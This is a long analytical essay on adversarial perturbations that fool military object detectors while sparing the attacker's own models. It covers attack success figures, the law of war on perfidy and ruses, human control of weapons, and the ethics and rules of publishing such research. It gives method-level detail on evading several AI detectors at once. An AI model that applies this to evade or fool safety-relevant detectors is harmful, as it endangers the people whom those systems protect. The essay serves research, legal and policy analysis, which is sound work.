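An attacker who knows that a defender compares several models can try to fool them all at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this with full access to several combined defences. One used 21 classifiers of handwritten digits, most of them trained on only some of the digits, and treated disagreement as a sign of attack. For every image tested, the team got all the classifiers that could output the chosen wrong digit to agree on it. This took 81% more distortion than fooling one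 ordinary classifier, but the changes were still small.

They also combined three separate checkers for CIFAR-10 photographs and rejected an image if any checker flagged it. Evading all three took about 60% more distortion than attacking an unprotected network, but the changes remained imperceptible. The checkers shared some weaknesses. Images made to evade either of two checkers also evaded the third 92% to 96% of the time, although images made to evade the third evaded the others only 18% to 21% of the time.

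A selective attacker must also avoid fooling the friendly model. The linear classifier example gives a rough idea of how much harder this becomes. Suppose all the models' weight vectors, including the friendly one, are at 60 degrees to each other. As before, every model scores the original input +1, and the attacker must lower the score from each of the defender's models to −0.2 while keeping the friendly model's score at +0.2 or more.

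| Defender's models | Smallest change that fools them all | Friendly score if the attacker ignores it | Smallest selective change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | +0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.39 | +0.20 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.47 | +0.10 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.62 | −0.09 | 1.67 |

An attacker targeting one or two models doesn't need to account for the friendly model to avoid fooling it, but an attacker targeting ten does. Even with ten targets, the selective change is only 39% longer than with one, so adding models makes the attack harder but not impossible.

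Printed patterns may be more affected, because they have less room for a longer change. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that computing a patch against three detectors worked better than using two, but settled for two because the third added so much computation. Using more models made patches less effective against Wu and colleagues' randomised detectors. The highest success rate against the full system was 25.7% for patches computed with two generated versions and 18.4% for patches computed with ten. Adding a term to make the versions agree, and so avoid suspicion, also weakened the attack.

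Chen and colleagues had to make a similar compromise when they attacked their own comparison. When the attack fooled both models without trying to make them agree, the consistency score was 0.34. Adding a term that rewarded agreement raised it to 0.52, still well below the 0.91 for ordinary images, and both models remained almost useless. A perturbed image now had a lower score than an ordinary one 95% of the time. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the defender would catch only about half of these attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1 image in 1,000 were an attack, about 1 alarm in 21 would be real.

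In both cases, the same people designed the defence and the attack on it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with their own attacks, so a determined outsider might do better here.

An enemy on the battlefield would usually know less than these attackers did. An army could put one model on its drones and keep a different one at headquarters, so that capturing a drone would reveal only one of the two. The enemy would then have to compute a pattern that fooled both the captured model and one it had never seen, without fooling its own model.

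## Is it lawful to deceive an enemy's detector?

The law of war lets armies deceive each other within limits, set mainly by Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The article permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make it act recklessly, and lists as examples "the use of camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation". It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading adversaries to believe that the law of war protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that confidence. The classic example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Soldiers would stop accepting surrenders if such tricks became common.

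The prohibition on perfidy depends on the result as well as the deception. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that Article 37 doesn't cover a perfidious act that only destroys a building or a car. A separate rule bans the misuse of protected emblems such as the red cross, even if nobody is harmed.

The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, and both dispute which kinds of harm its rule on perfidy covers. The United States, for example, doesn't accept that the rule prohibits capture by perfidy. The older Hague Regulations of 1907 ban killing or wounding "treacherously" and still apply alongside Article 37.

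None of these rules mentions adversarial perturbations. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, found no binding law written for such countermeasures, so lawyers have to apply the general rules.

### A tank that a classifier reads as a lorry

A pattern that makes a classifier label a tank as an army lorry is an ordinary ruse. The enemy may attack army lorries too, so the disguise doesn't falsely suggest that the tank is legally protected. According to Henderson and colleagues, land vehicles don't need to carry markings, as long as they don't carry false ones. Dazzle paint like that on some Russian trucks therefore breaks no rule on markings.

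Causing a detector to output the label "civilian lorry" is a harder case, because Article 37 lists pretending to be a civilian as an example of perfidy. Henderson and colleagues distinguish between deliberately inviting the enemy's confidence and exploiting its failure to notice something. They consider a fish-shaped unmanned submarine closer to camouflage than to perfidy. By the same reasoning, a pattern that prevents a detector from registering anything is camouflage, while one computed to produce the lorry label is closer to a disguise.

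Disguising a tank as a civilian vehicle may be lawful if the tank doesn't use the disguise to attack. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), published by Articles of War, a legal forum at West Point, Kwik and Wiese conclude that using software to disguise a military computer network as civilian seems permissible if the purpose is purely defensive. The same probably applies to a tank that gets past an enemy drone as a "civilian lorry" and drives away.

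The tank's crew may be committing perfidy if it uses the disguise to get close to enemy soldiers and kill them. Lawyers disagree about such cases even when the disguise is meant to fool people. Henderson and colleagues mention the debate over the 2008 killing of Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah, reportedly by a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle.

### A tank that only machines read as an ambulance

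Suppose a pattern on a tank makes the enemy's detector classify it as an ambulance, while people still see a tank. Painting a red cross on the tank would clearly be illegal. Kwik and Wiese argue that misusing the emblem is itself the violation, whether it deceives a person or a machine.

But a computed pattern doesn't have to contain anything a person would recognise as a red cross. Henderson and colleagues stress that the emblem rule covers only emblems, signs and signals, not every false claim to protection. A soldier breaks it by wearing a false Red Cross armband to get into a prison camp, but not by merely claiming to be from the Red Cross. They therefore doubt that altering an enemy's targeting database to show a headquarters as a hospital would always be illegal, unless the database uses the emblem itself. The ambulance pattern is similar, since it changes the label without displaying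 the emblem.

If the emblem rule doesn't apply, only the rule on perfidy is left. It can apply only if the tank's crew goes on to kill, injure or capture someone, and only if a detector's output counts as an adversary's "confidence".

### Can a detector have "confidence"?

This dispute began with cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial guide to the law governing them, describes an attack in which a pacemaker accepts malicious software because it appears to come from the manufacturer. Most of the manual's experts considered this perfidy. A minority objected that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

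Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, defended the minority view in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020), partly on the basis of wording. Article 37 refers to an adversary who can believe something and can be killed or injured, which describes a person. The rules of the International Criminal Court and of US military commissions are more explicit, since they require the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". In Price's view, a computer only carries out its programming.

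Price also argues that the rule exists to preserve trust between people, so that wars can end and civilians are safer, not to let armies trust their own software. The law already allows an army to use its enemy's passwords, because armies are expected to guard them, and Price would treat military computer systems the same way.

Price also argues that a broad rule on perfidy would prohibit most cyber operations, because almost everything in cyberspace is civilian and malicious software can hardly hide without looking civilian. This argument doesn't transfer well to the battlefield, where armies have many ways to hide tanks without disguising them as ambulances.

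Price thinks the strongest objection to the narrow reading is that it treats equivalent acts differently. If the pacemaker's owner has to tap a button to accept the false update, the attack deceives a person and is perfidy, but if the pacemaker accepts the update automatically, the same software kills the same person and the attack is not perfidy. Price concedes that this seems arbitrary but replies that the offence lies in deceiving someone, and that nobody was deceived in the automatic case.

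White, Kwik and Velenczei take the opposite view in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's software classifies it as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill people. They argue that the legal test should be what the signal caused the enemy to do. If the software held fire because it classified the convoy as protected, the enemy relied on the signal, whether or not the software can believe anything.

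They also apply this to adversarial perturbations, including a signal that sounds like random noise to people but that a machine identifies as a medical convoy. This is very close to the ambulance case. On their reading, the tank's crew would commit perfidy by deliberately using the false label to kill enemy soldiers.

Their main reason is what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably an army's weapons spare ambulances, the more an enemy gains by imitating them. If the law allowed such imitation, armies would have an incentive to make their weapons ignore signs of protection, and real ambulances would be in more danger.

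Two of the three authors had recently favoured the narrower reading. Kwik wrote in 2024 that "machines cannot be fooled into anything". Velenczei concluded in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) that the scope for perfidy against an autonomous system was "highly limited, if not impossible" as lawyers currently understood the law, but noted a debate about whether the law should change. An army's legal advisers could reasonably adopt either reading today.

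Price has the stronger argument from the text, but White and colleagues argue better from the rule's purpose. Price also recognises the danger behind the compliance paradox, and discusses stickers that a weapon would classify as a red cross but people couldn't see. The proposed solution would extend the emblem rule to images that a machine would classify as an emblem. This would be clearer than stretching the word "confidence", and it would apply even if nobody was killed. But states would have to agree to it. Until they do, using the ambulance tank might break neither rule on Price's reading, even if its crew killed people.

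The two readings are closer when a person relies on the detector. If an operator sees the label "ambulance" and cancels a strike, the pattern has deceived a human, but it hasn't if the operator looks at the video and sees a tank. The readings differ again if the software removes supposed ambulances from the list before the operator sees it. White and colleagues would still say that the enemy relied on the label, while Price's reasoning suggests that nobody was deceived.

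Perfidy also requires intent, which may be hard to prove. In Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned sunglasses make an enemy tank classify them as Red Cross staff. Their own side can't see the tank's output, so it may know only that the sunglasses work. Intent could be easier to prove in a targeted attack. If an army computed a pattern to produce the label "ambulance", its code would be evidence of that aim. In an untargeted attack, where the army accepted any label except "tank", the false claim to protection could be accidental.

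### A pattern that makes handbags look like rifles

Suppose an army distributes handbags with a pattern that causes the enemy's automatic guns to classify the bags as rifles, and the guns shoot the people carrying them. The legal question is whether the army has carried out an attack using the enemy's guns. This isn't perfidy, because the army hasn't feigned any legal protection.

Kwik gives a similar example, in which an army hands out turtle figurines at a market in an occupied town and the occupier's guns kill dozens of civilians. It is based on an experiment at MIT, where researchers 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when they turned it around.

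Whether the army has attacked anyone matters because attackers have stricter duties. They must check that their target is military, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. An army that is not attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh the expected harm to them against its military advantage.

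Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Handing out bags isn't violent in itself, but lawyers faced the same problem with cyber operations and now look mainly at the consequences. Kwik applies this approach to adversarial countermeasures, so the side that creates one takes on an attacker's duties if it intends the resulting violence or could reasonably foresee it.

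| What the countermeasure is meant to do | Example | Is it an attack under Kwik's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the enemy's weapons on its own forces | The enemy's software identifies its own tanks as hostile | Yes |
| Turn the enemy's weapons on civilians | Guns read handbags as rifles | Yes |
| Make the enemy waste its fire on anything at all | Drones detect tanks that aren't there | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
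| Make the enemy's system less accurate | Any error will do | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Hide the army's own forces | A detector misses soldiers in patterned uniforms | Usually not |

If the army wanted the guns to kill civilians, it violated the ban on attacking them, and those responsible may have committed a war crime. If it only wanted to draw fire away from its own soldiers, using the bags would still be an attack, because the army could easily foresee what would happen in a busy market. Even if it weren't an attack, Kwik argues that the duty of constant care would prohibit an action that would obviously cause a massacre.

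The handbag case is therefore fairly easy. The disagreement is about countermeasures whose makers foresee harm but don't choose who suffers it. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide by legal experts, suggests that the weapon's user keeps the attacker's duties if the other side only foresaw that the weapon would strike indiscriminately. Kwik would transfer those duties to the other side, because the user often can't detect the pattern in time to prevent the harm.

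### Objections to the foreseeability test

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, calls a countermeasure a "parry" if it deflects a weapon without choosing a new target. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he argues that it is difficult to call a parry an attack, because the violence still comes from the side that fired. The case for calling a side the attacker is much stronger if it takes full control of a missile and uses it against the enemy. Boothby accepts that many cases fall between these two.

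Maxime Nijs sides with Kwik in Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026). In Nijs's example, an army jams the satellite navigation of drones heading for its headquarters, and one drone hits an apartment building. Nijs considers the jamming an attack on the drones, which are lawful targets, and treats the deaths in the building as incidental harm. The army may therefore jam the drones, but it has to weigh the expected deaths against the benefit and consider safer defences, such as shooting the drones down.

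This answers the worry that the test would make self-defence illegal. But Nijs concludes that the side that launched the drones doesn't have to count deaths caused by jamming when it judges whether its own attack is proportionate. Transferring responsibility to the defender in this way could make it easier to justify firing into a city. Kwik and Nijs both limit this effect by requiring the weapon's user to protect it against known kinds of interference. Kwik adds that users must keep monitoring their systems and intervene if civilians are in unexpected danger.

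The test may also be too broad. Kwik mentions false intelligence reports that Britain sent to Germany in the Second World War, which caused German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Misinformation is one of the ruses that Article 37 permits. If the British could foresee where the bombs would fall, the same test would make them the attackers of their own civilians. Kwik could reply that the test applies only to countermeasures against AI. But his main reason for transferring responsibility is that the deceived side can't see through the deception, and the German commanders couldn't either.

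It can also be hard to tell how much harm a countermeasure caused. In *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), a commander redirects an incoming missile in order to accuse the enemy of a war crime, and the missile kills civilians. Investigators can't determine whether more or fewer people would have suffered without the interference.

Kwik admits that it is hard to say how certain harm must be before it counts as foreseeable. An army that corrupts an enemy's training data may not know where the enemy will use the finished model months later. With a swarm of drones that influence each other's behaviour, both sides may be unable to predict the effect of an attack, and the foreseeability test may not identify anyone as responsible.

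Events in the Baltic states show that earlier incidents can make harm foreseeable. In May 2026, three drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one exploded at an oil storage facility. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted Ukrainian drones. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States* also considers a less deliberate explanation, that jamming made a drone rely on its onboard AI and the AI mistook the Latvian facility for a similar-looking Russian one.

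Latvia was not a party to the war, so different rules apply. *Just Security* argues that Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty whether or not it foresaw the incursions. But foreseeability does matter under the law of neutrality, and similar incidents in March should have alerted Russia to the risk. Similarly, an army that had seen an adversarial pattern cause one shooting could hardly argue that the next was unforeseeable.

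### Does sparing one's own detectors make harm easier to foresee?

None of these legal writers discusses patterns designed to leave the army's own detectors unaffected, so any answer is an inference from how such attacks work. By the time a selective pattern is ready, the army normally knows how the object is labeled by both its own detector and the surrogate it uses for the enemy's. If tests showed the surrogate labeling handbags as rifles, the army couldn't credibly claim to have no idea what the enemy's guns might do.

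Most of this knowledge comes from fooling the surrogate, though, so an army that didn't care about its own detector would have it too. An army that spares its own detector mainly learns that its own guns won't react to the handbags. This may make it less cautious, because only the enemy's weapons endanger civilians. It also learns that a detector can classify the bags correctly, which makes it harder to blame a shooting on the general unreliability of such systems.

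The army still can't be sure that the pattern will fool the enemy's model, since perturbations often fail to transfer from one model to another. Kwik doesn't set a minimum probability, but harm can be foreseeable without being likely. A one-in-ten chance that automatic guns will fire into a market seems more than enough to make the harm foreseeable, but a remote chance that a pattern for hiding a tank will make the enemy's detector mistake a nearby bus for a tank probably isn't.

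### Human control

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, see these weaknesses as a reason to keep weapons under "meaningful human control". The title refers to an experiment in which slight changes to pictures of school buses made a network label them ostriches. They argue that a person should take part in decisions to use force as a fail-safe, because a human operator would never make that mistake.

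This argument is particularly strong when selective evasion fools the detector but not human observers. In the handbag case, an operator who looked at the video before the guns fired would see people carrying shopping. Human control helps less when a pattern hides a tank from the software that chooses what the operator sees.

Operators also need information that the attacker hasn't corrupted. Amoroso and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can target both the advice software gives people and its explanations for that advice. In one experiment, the software still labeled a slightly altered picture of a truck correctly, but its explanation attributed the label to the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on such explanations would be a poor safeguard.

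Amoroso and colleagues describe a consensus among states that people should have meaningful control over all weapons. But when they wrote, states had not yet made this a specific treaty obligation, and it was unclear what such control would require in practice. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an adversarial attack can suddenly make a predictable weapon unpredictable. A strict reading of the recommended ban might therefore include any autonomous weapon whose detector an enemy could fool.

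Inspectors would also struggle to check whether a person had made the decision, since a person's role isn't visible from outside and an army could change the software after an inspection. Amoroso and colleagues favour a "glass box" rule, which would require weapons to record the operator's role in each engagement and store the record securely. If the records also included the detector's labels, they could help settle disputes like the ambulance case by showing whether the software held fire on its own or an operator believed the false label.

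## Should these attacks be published?

Research on adversarial perturbations is dual-use, meaning the same result can protect people or harm them. A company can test its detector against a newly published attack before selling the detector. A smuggler can use the same attack to get past that detector, and two armies can use it against each other.

Most researchers who publish attacks give a defensive reason. For example, *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) argues that public documentation helps developers build more robust models, and that determined adversaries could discover the weakness anyway. The team also released its test data and code, which it said were for defensive use.

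Unusually, Kwon and colleagues openly propose using the method in their friend-safe papers on a battlefield. Chen, who ran the wargame with the airfield, likewise proposes "military deception" and looks for openings at each stage of an enemy's attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage.

A paper's stated purpose doesn't limit who can use its results or show who funded it. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined 91 papers on adversarial machine learning from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research. Military funders supported 32 of them, and the researchers generally didn't discuss how their funding might affect the work's impact. Military funding doesn't imply an offensive purpose. DARPA's GARD programme, for example, paid for defences.

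### The case for publication

Publishing an attack helps defenders prepare if they didn't know about it, but most of them already know about adversarial perturbations. By 2020, CERT, a US centre that tracks security flaws, had issued a public note warning that classifiers trained in the standard way are open to arbitrary misclassification. Another demonstration that an image classifier can fail adds little to that warning.

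Some research on selective evasion has clear defensive value because it reveals less obvious weaknesses. For example, a company that tests only its original network needs to know about attacks like DIVA, which fool the compressed copy.

Warning defenders about an attack does not give them a way to stop it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that carry out hacking, and found that 57% acknowledged the potential for misuse but only 15% reported countermeasures, or 33% if generic security advice is counted. Hacking agents differ from perturbations, but the gap suggests that researchers often justify an attack by its value to defenders without giving them much to use.

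Supporters of publication also argue that attackers would find the method anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call "counterfactual possession" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. This seems likely for the basic friend-safe method, which only adds a second model's loss to a standard attack. A well-funded army could probably have worked out the idea. Several other groups have used similar objectives, but this doesn't prove independent discovery because some of them may have known the earlier papers.

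In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, and two master's students soon built and published their own version. They had OpenAI's published research to work from, so this well-known case is weaker evidence than it seems that others would discover an unpublished attack on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many people can rebuild a system from a paper, but far fewer could have had the original idea.

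They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could reason this way, so they suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

The best argument for publication is that secrecy can hide weak defences. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018) count 18 published defences that later studies found weaker than reported, including the ten checkers that Carlini and Wagner defeated. The defences' inventors had tested them and believed they worked. If the inventors had kept the methods secret, users might have gone on relying on them.

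This shows that outsiders need to attack a defence, but not that everyone must see the results. DARPA's SABER red team, for example, has published no results. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire's observation that armies don't publish the locations of their land mines, because they have little to learn from outsiders. An army has more to learn from outsiders about its detectors, because the inventors of defences have often misjudged them.

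Publishing a working defence can also help attackers. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles, and its developers built a program to detect them. When they used the program to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Someone with a copy of an army's checker could filter perturbed images in the same way.

### The case for restraint

Publishing code lets less skilled people carry out an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it.

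Suppose 100 groups want to evade a detector. Ten could invent the method themselves, 20 more could apply it after reading a paper, and another 40 would need working code. The remaining 30 couldn't use it even with the code. Publishing the paper would raise the number of capable groups from 10 to 30, and adding the code would raise it to 70. Withholding the code would therefore prevent two-thirds of the increase, while skilled defenders could still study the method.

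Publication helps an attacker less if the code only slightly changes a standard attack, because free software libraries already contain those attacks. It helps more if the engineering is the difficult part. Making a pattern that works on a real vehicle takes a lot of testing, but anyone with a printer can copy the finished design. The design may therefore be more sensitive than the objective or the code behind it.

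Another concern is that methods developed for war could defeat civilian screening. Kwon's group has used the friend-safe method to attack face and gait recognition, which civilian surveillance also uses. The risk is greater if a civilian detector is built on the same public base model as a military one.

People who want to evade civilian filters may not need this research. Gilmer and colleagues describe people getting pirated videos, such as one of a boxing match, past copyright filters by cropping them or filming a television screen. Viewers don't mind because they can still watch the match. People using these methods would have little use for a paper on nearly invisible perturbations.

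### Software flaws and shared weaknesses

The strongest reason for restraint may be that defenders can't fix the underlying weakness quickly. Security researchers' established practices for publishing flaws developed around software that vendors can repair.

*On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes three options for disclosing a flaw. A researcher can tell only the vendor, which may then ignore the problem. Publishing everything immediately puts pressure on the vendor but gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. The usual compromise, called responsible disclosure, is to tell the vendor privately and set a date for publication.

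This works well for software because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers may install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The researcher, who came from computer security, said the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing a flaw that building owners couldn't easily fix.

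If a researcher finds one pattern that hides a truck from one company's detector, the company can retrain the detector on that pattern and send out an update. But if the researcher finds a general method for computing such patterns, retraining on one pattern won't stop the others, and adversarial training is only a partial remedy. Waiting a few months before publishing the general method would therefore achieve little, unless someone was close to a better defence.

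It is also unclear whom to notify about a weakness that most classifiers share. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), for a leading security conference, suggests contacting a coordinating body such as the US agency CISA when a flaw affects many organisations. CISA can pass on a warning, but it can't supply a patch if none exists. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) raises a similar difficulty with a hypothetical flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

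In the military case, the enemy owns the vulnerable model. An army that wants to use a friend-safe attack won't notify the enemy, and it has a good reason not to publish the attack, because the enemy could then train its model to resist it. Researchers who publish such an attack make the method available to both sides.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change. They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. This attack relies on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

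This reason applies only partly to detectors. The owner of a detector can retrain it, add a second sensor or ask a person to check its output, all without changing how society works. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is built into the fundamentals of a system, and vulnerability to adversarial perturbations so far seems to be.

Under their framework, the answer therefore differs between parts of the same project. Publishing a general method or showing that a defence fails seems reasonable, because skilled attackers could probably find the method themselves and defenders need to know which protections fail. The case for withholding a finished pattern that works against a detector in use is much stronger, at least until the detector's owner has had time to retrain it. The framework covers only security, so publication may still be worthwhile for its scientific value even when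 it helps attackers somewhat more than defenders.

### Are these the attacks that real attackers would use?

Both sides of this debate assume that the research matters to real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues doubt this for much of the field. They mainly criticise papers on defences against small perturbations, but the criticism also applies to the attacks those papers assume.

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over 50 papers used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random, correctly classified image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make the altered version indistinguishable from the original, and couldn't find a compelling example. Spammers, for instance, write their messages from scratch.

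"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" compares an adversarial stop sign with one that someone has knocked over. Knocking over the sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and stops every car from detecting it. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could use mud or a retractable cover, which would also prevent a human reviewer from reading the plate.

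A defence against small perturbations may do nothing against cruder changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was then the best defence under the usual rules. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered the background and left the digit readable. In another test, they drew a single random line across the original image, trying a new line each time until the classifier made a mistake, which took a median of six attempts.

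The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on such images makes this easier. Gilmer and colleagues cite an adversarially trained model that was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the expected method were present at least 7.1% of the time. In the earlier example of a drone that examines 10,000 vehicles, 10 of which carry a pattern, the attack rate is 0.1%. The defence might still be worthwhile if missing one of those 10 were far worse than an ordinary mistake.

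If Gilmer and colleagues are right, many attack papers are both less dangerous and less useful than their authors suggest. A criminal gains little from a faint perturbation that is harder to make than a crude disguise, and a company gains little by defending against it. Publication helps defenders most when attackers already use the method. Gilmer and colleagues praise a study of spammers who misspelled words to get past filters. The spammers already knew the trick, so publishing it together with a better filter mostly helped defenders.

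Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of this. He thinks the number of mistakes a model can make matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. Perturbations can meet all three conditions. He also considers small perturbations worth studying as basic research.

Selective evasion is a partial exception to the stop-sign argument. Knocking over a sign affects both armies' vehicles, so it can't replace an attack that must spare one side. But an army could turn the sign around and tell its own vehicles to ignore it. This would need no access to the enemy's model and would also work on human drivers. The friend-safe method is useful only where sending such a message is impractical, for example because an ally's vehicles can't receive it or the enemy might intercept it.

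### Who is the attacker?

The debate so far has treated the detector's owner as the defender and anyone who evades detection as a threat. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) object that this takes the owner's side. A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Albert and colleagues also asked whom machine learning should be safe from, in response to DARPA's announcement that it must be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

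One of their examples is a form of selective evasion. Photographers who document protests could perturb their pictures before posting them, so that people could still see what happened but software would be less likely to identify the protesters. This spares the public and may target a police system. The protesters would call it a defence, but police investigating violence at the same protest might reasonably call it an attack.

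Publishing a defence can also cause harm, which complicates the usual assumption that only attacks are dangerous to publish. Albert, Penney and colleagues imagine a state that uses face recognition against peaceful protesters, who respond by wearing masks. The state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces, and the protesters switch to adversarial clothing. The state then uses a published defence toolkit to resist the clothing, and eventually turns to gait recognition or iris scans, making its surveillance more intrusive.

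Researchers rarely discuss this possibility. Albert and colleagues (2021) found that 62 of the 88 NeurIPS papers with a broader impact statement treated robustness as a goal in itself. Thirty-eight statements portrayed attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 gave no clear position. The conference required these statements, so some researchers may have written what they thought reviewers wanted. The people who classified the statements also favour using attacks for social purposes, which could have influenced their judgement in unclear cases.

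*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes treating such uses as a research field of its own. But once a protester's pattern is published, robbers can use it too, and the police can train their detectors against it. Notifying the camera's manufacturer before publication would let the police do that training before any protester had used the pattern. Someone who regards the surveillance itself as the harm therefore has reason to reject responsible disclosure.

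Koch and colleagues found a similar difference between fields. In their samples, 16 of 23 security papers reported notifying a responsible party, compared with 4 of 19 papers on privacy violations. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because a company with a security flaw is usually a victim too, whereas a company that collects data illegally may be causing the harm.

### What conferences require

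Conferences can influence publication more directly than most institutions, because researchers want their papers accepted. Koch and colleagues examined the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. They describe responsible disclosure as a practical requirement for security papers, but most of the calls contained no specific rule about it.

The USENIX Security Symposium has had some of the most detailed rules, and it relaxed one of them for 2027. The table compares its last two calls for papers with the NeurIPS code of ethics.

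| | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of ethics | Mandatory appendix | Strongly encouraged, no longer mandatory | Authors should state known or expected consequences |
| Notifying the owner of a vulnerable system | Expected as soon as researchers find the flaw, unless they justify a delay | No separate rule, but a pointer to the 2026 guidelines | Authors should follow the owner's disclosure procedure |
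| Releasing code and data | Expected at submission, with exceptions | Expected on acceptance, with exceptions | Enough information to reproduce the results |

Both USENIX calls allow researchers to withhold attack code. The 2026 call allows this when releasing the code would let people misuse it before defences are in place. The 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" as a valid reason but asks researchers to show reviewers the code if possible. This is a sensible compromise because reviewers can check the results without the code being made public.

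Researchers can also ask USENIX to delay a paper. For the 2027 conference, papers accepted in the first round would normally appear online after the final deadline in January, but an embargo can hold them until 11 August. That delay of nearly seven months may give one company time to retrain its detector, but it is unlikely to be long enough to remove a weakness that the field has known about for over a decade.

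The 2026 guidelines add that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it. The 2027 call still allows reviewers to reject papers on ethical grounds. Outsiders can't easily tell how often conferences do this. NeurIPS (2026), for example, doesn't publicly label the papers it flags for ethics review, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the reviews.

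The NeurIPS code rejects research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. A friend-safe road sign probably falls outside this rule because it misdirects a vehicle, but a pattern meant to turn an enemy's guns on its own soldiers might break it. The code also strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people privacy. A researcher who finds a way around a police camera could face conflicting advice, because reporting the flaw through the owner's disclosure procedure might strengthen the surveillance.

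Practice varies outside these conferences too. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on text and image models, found that some researchers release their code, some delay it and some notify vendors. The survey explains how attacks work but leaves out harmful prompts and attack code. It recommends contacting a model's provider before publishing an attack that transfers to a commercial system.

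### Legal risks and export controls

Researchers who test a commercial detector may also worry about the law. In the United States, the main concern is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) considered how the Act applies to a paying customer who sends inputs to an image-recognition service and sees only its outputs.

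They concluded that evasion by itself was unlikely to break the law, because the customer only gets a wrong answer, without bypassing a login or damaging the system. Building a copy of the model from its answers was legally riskier. At the time, courts in some parts of the country treated breaking a service's terms of use as exceeding authorised access, and those terms often prohibit reverse engineering. This matters for selective evasion because an attacker who can't inspect a model may need to build such a copy.

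Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrower reading, which it did in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. The court held that people who are allowed to access information don't exceed their authorised access just by using it for an improper purpose. It left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put information off limits. In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) records.

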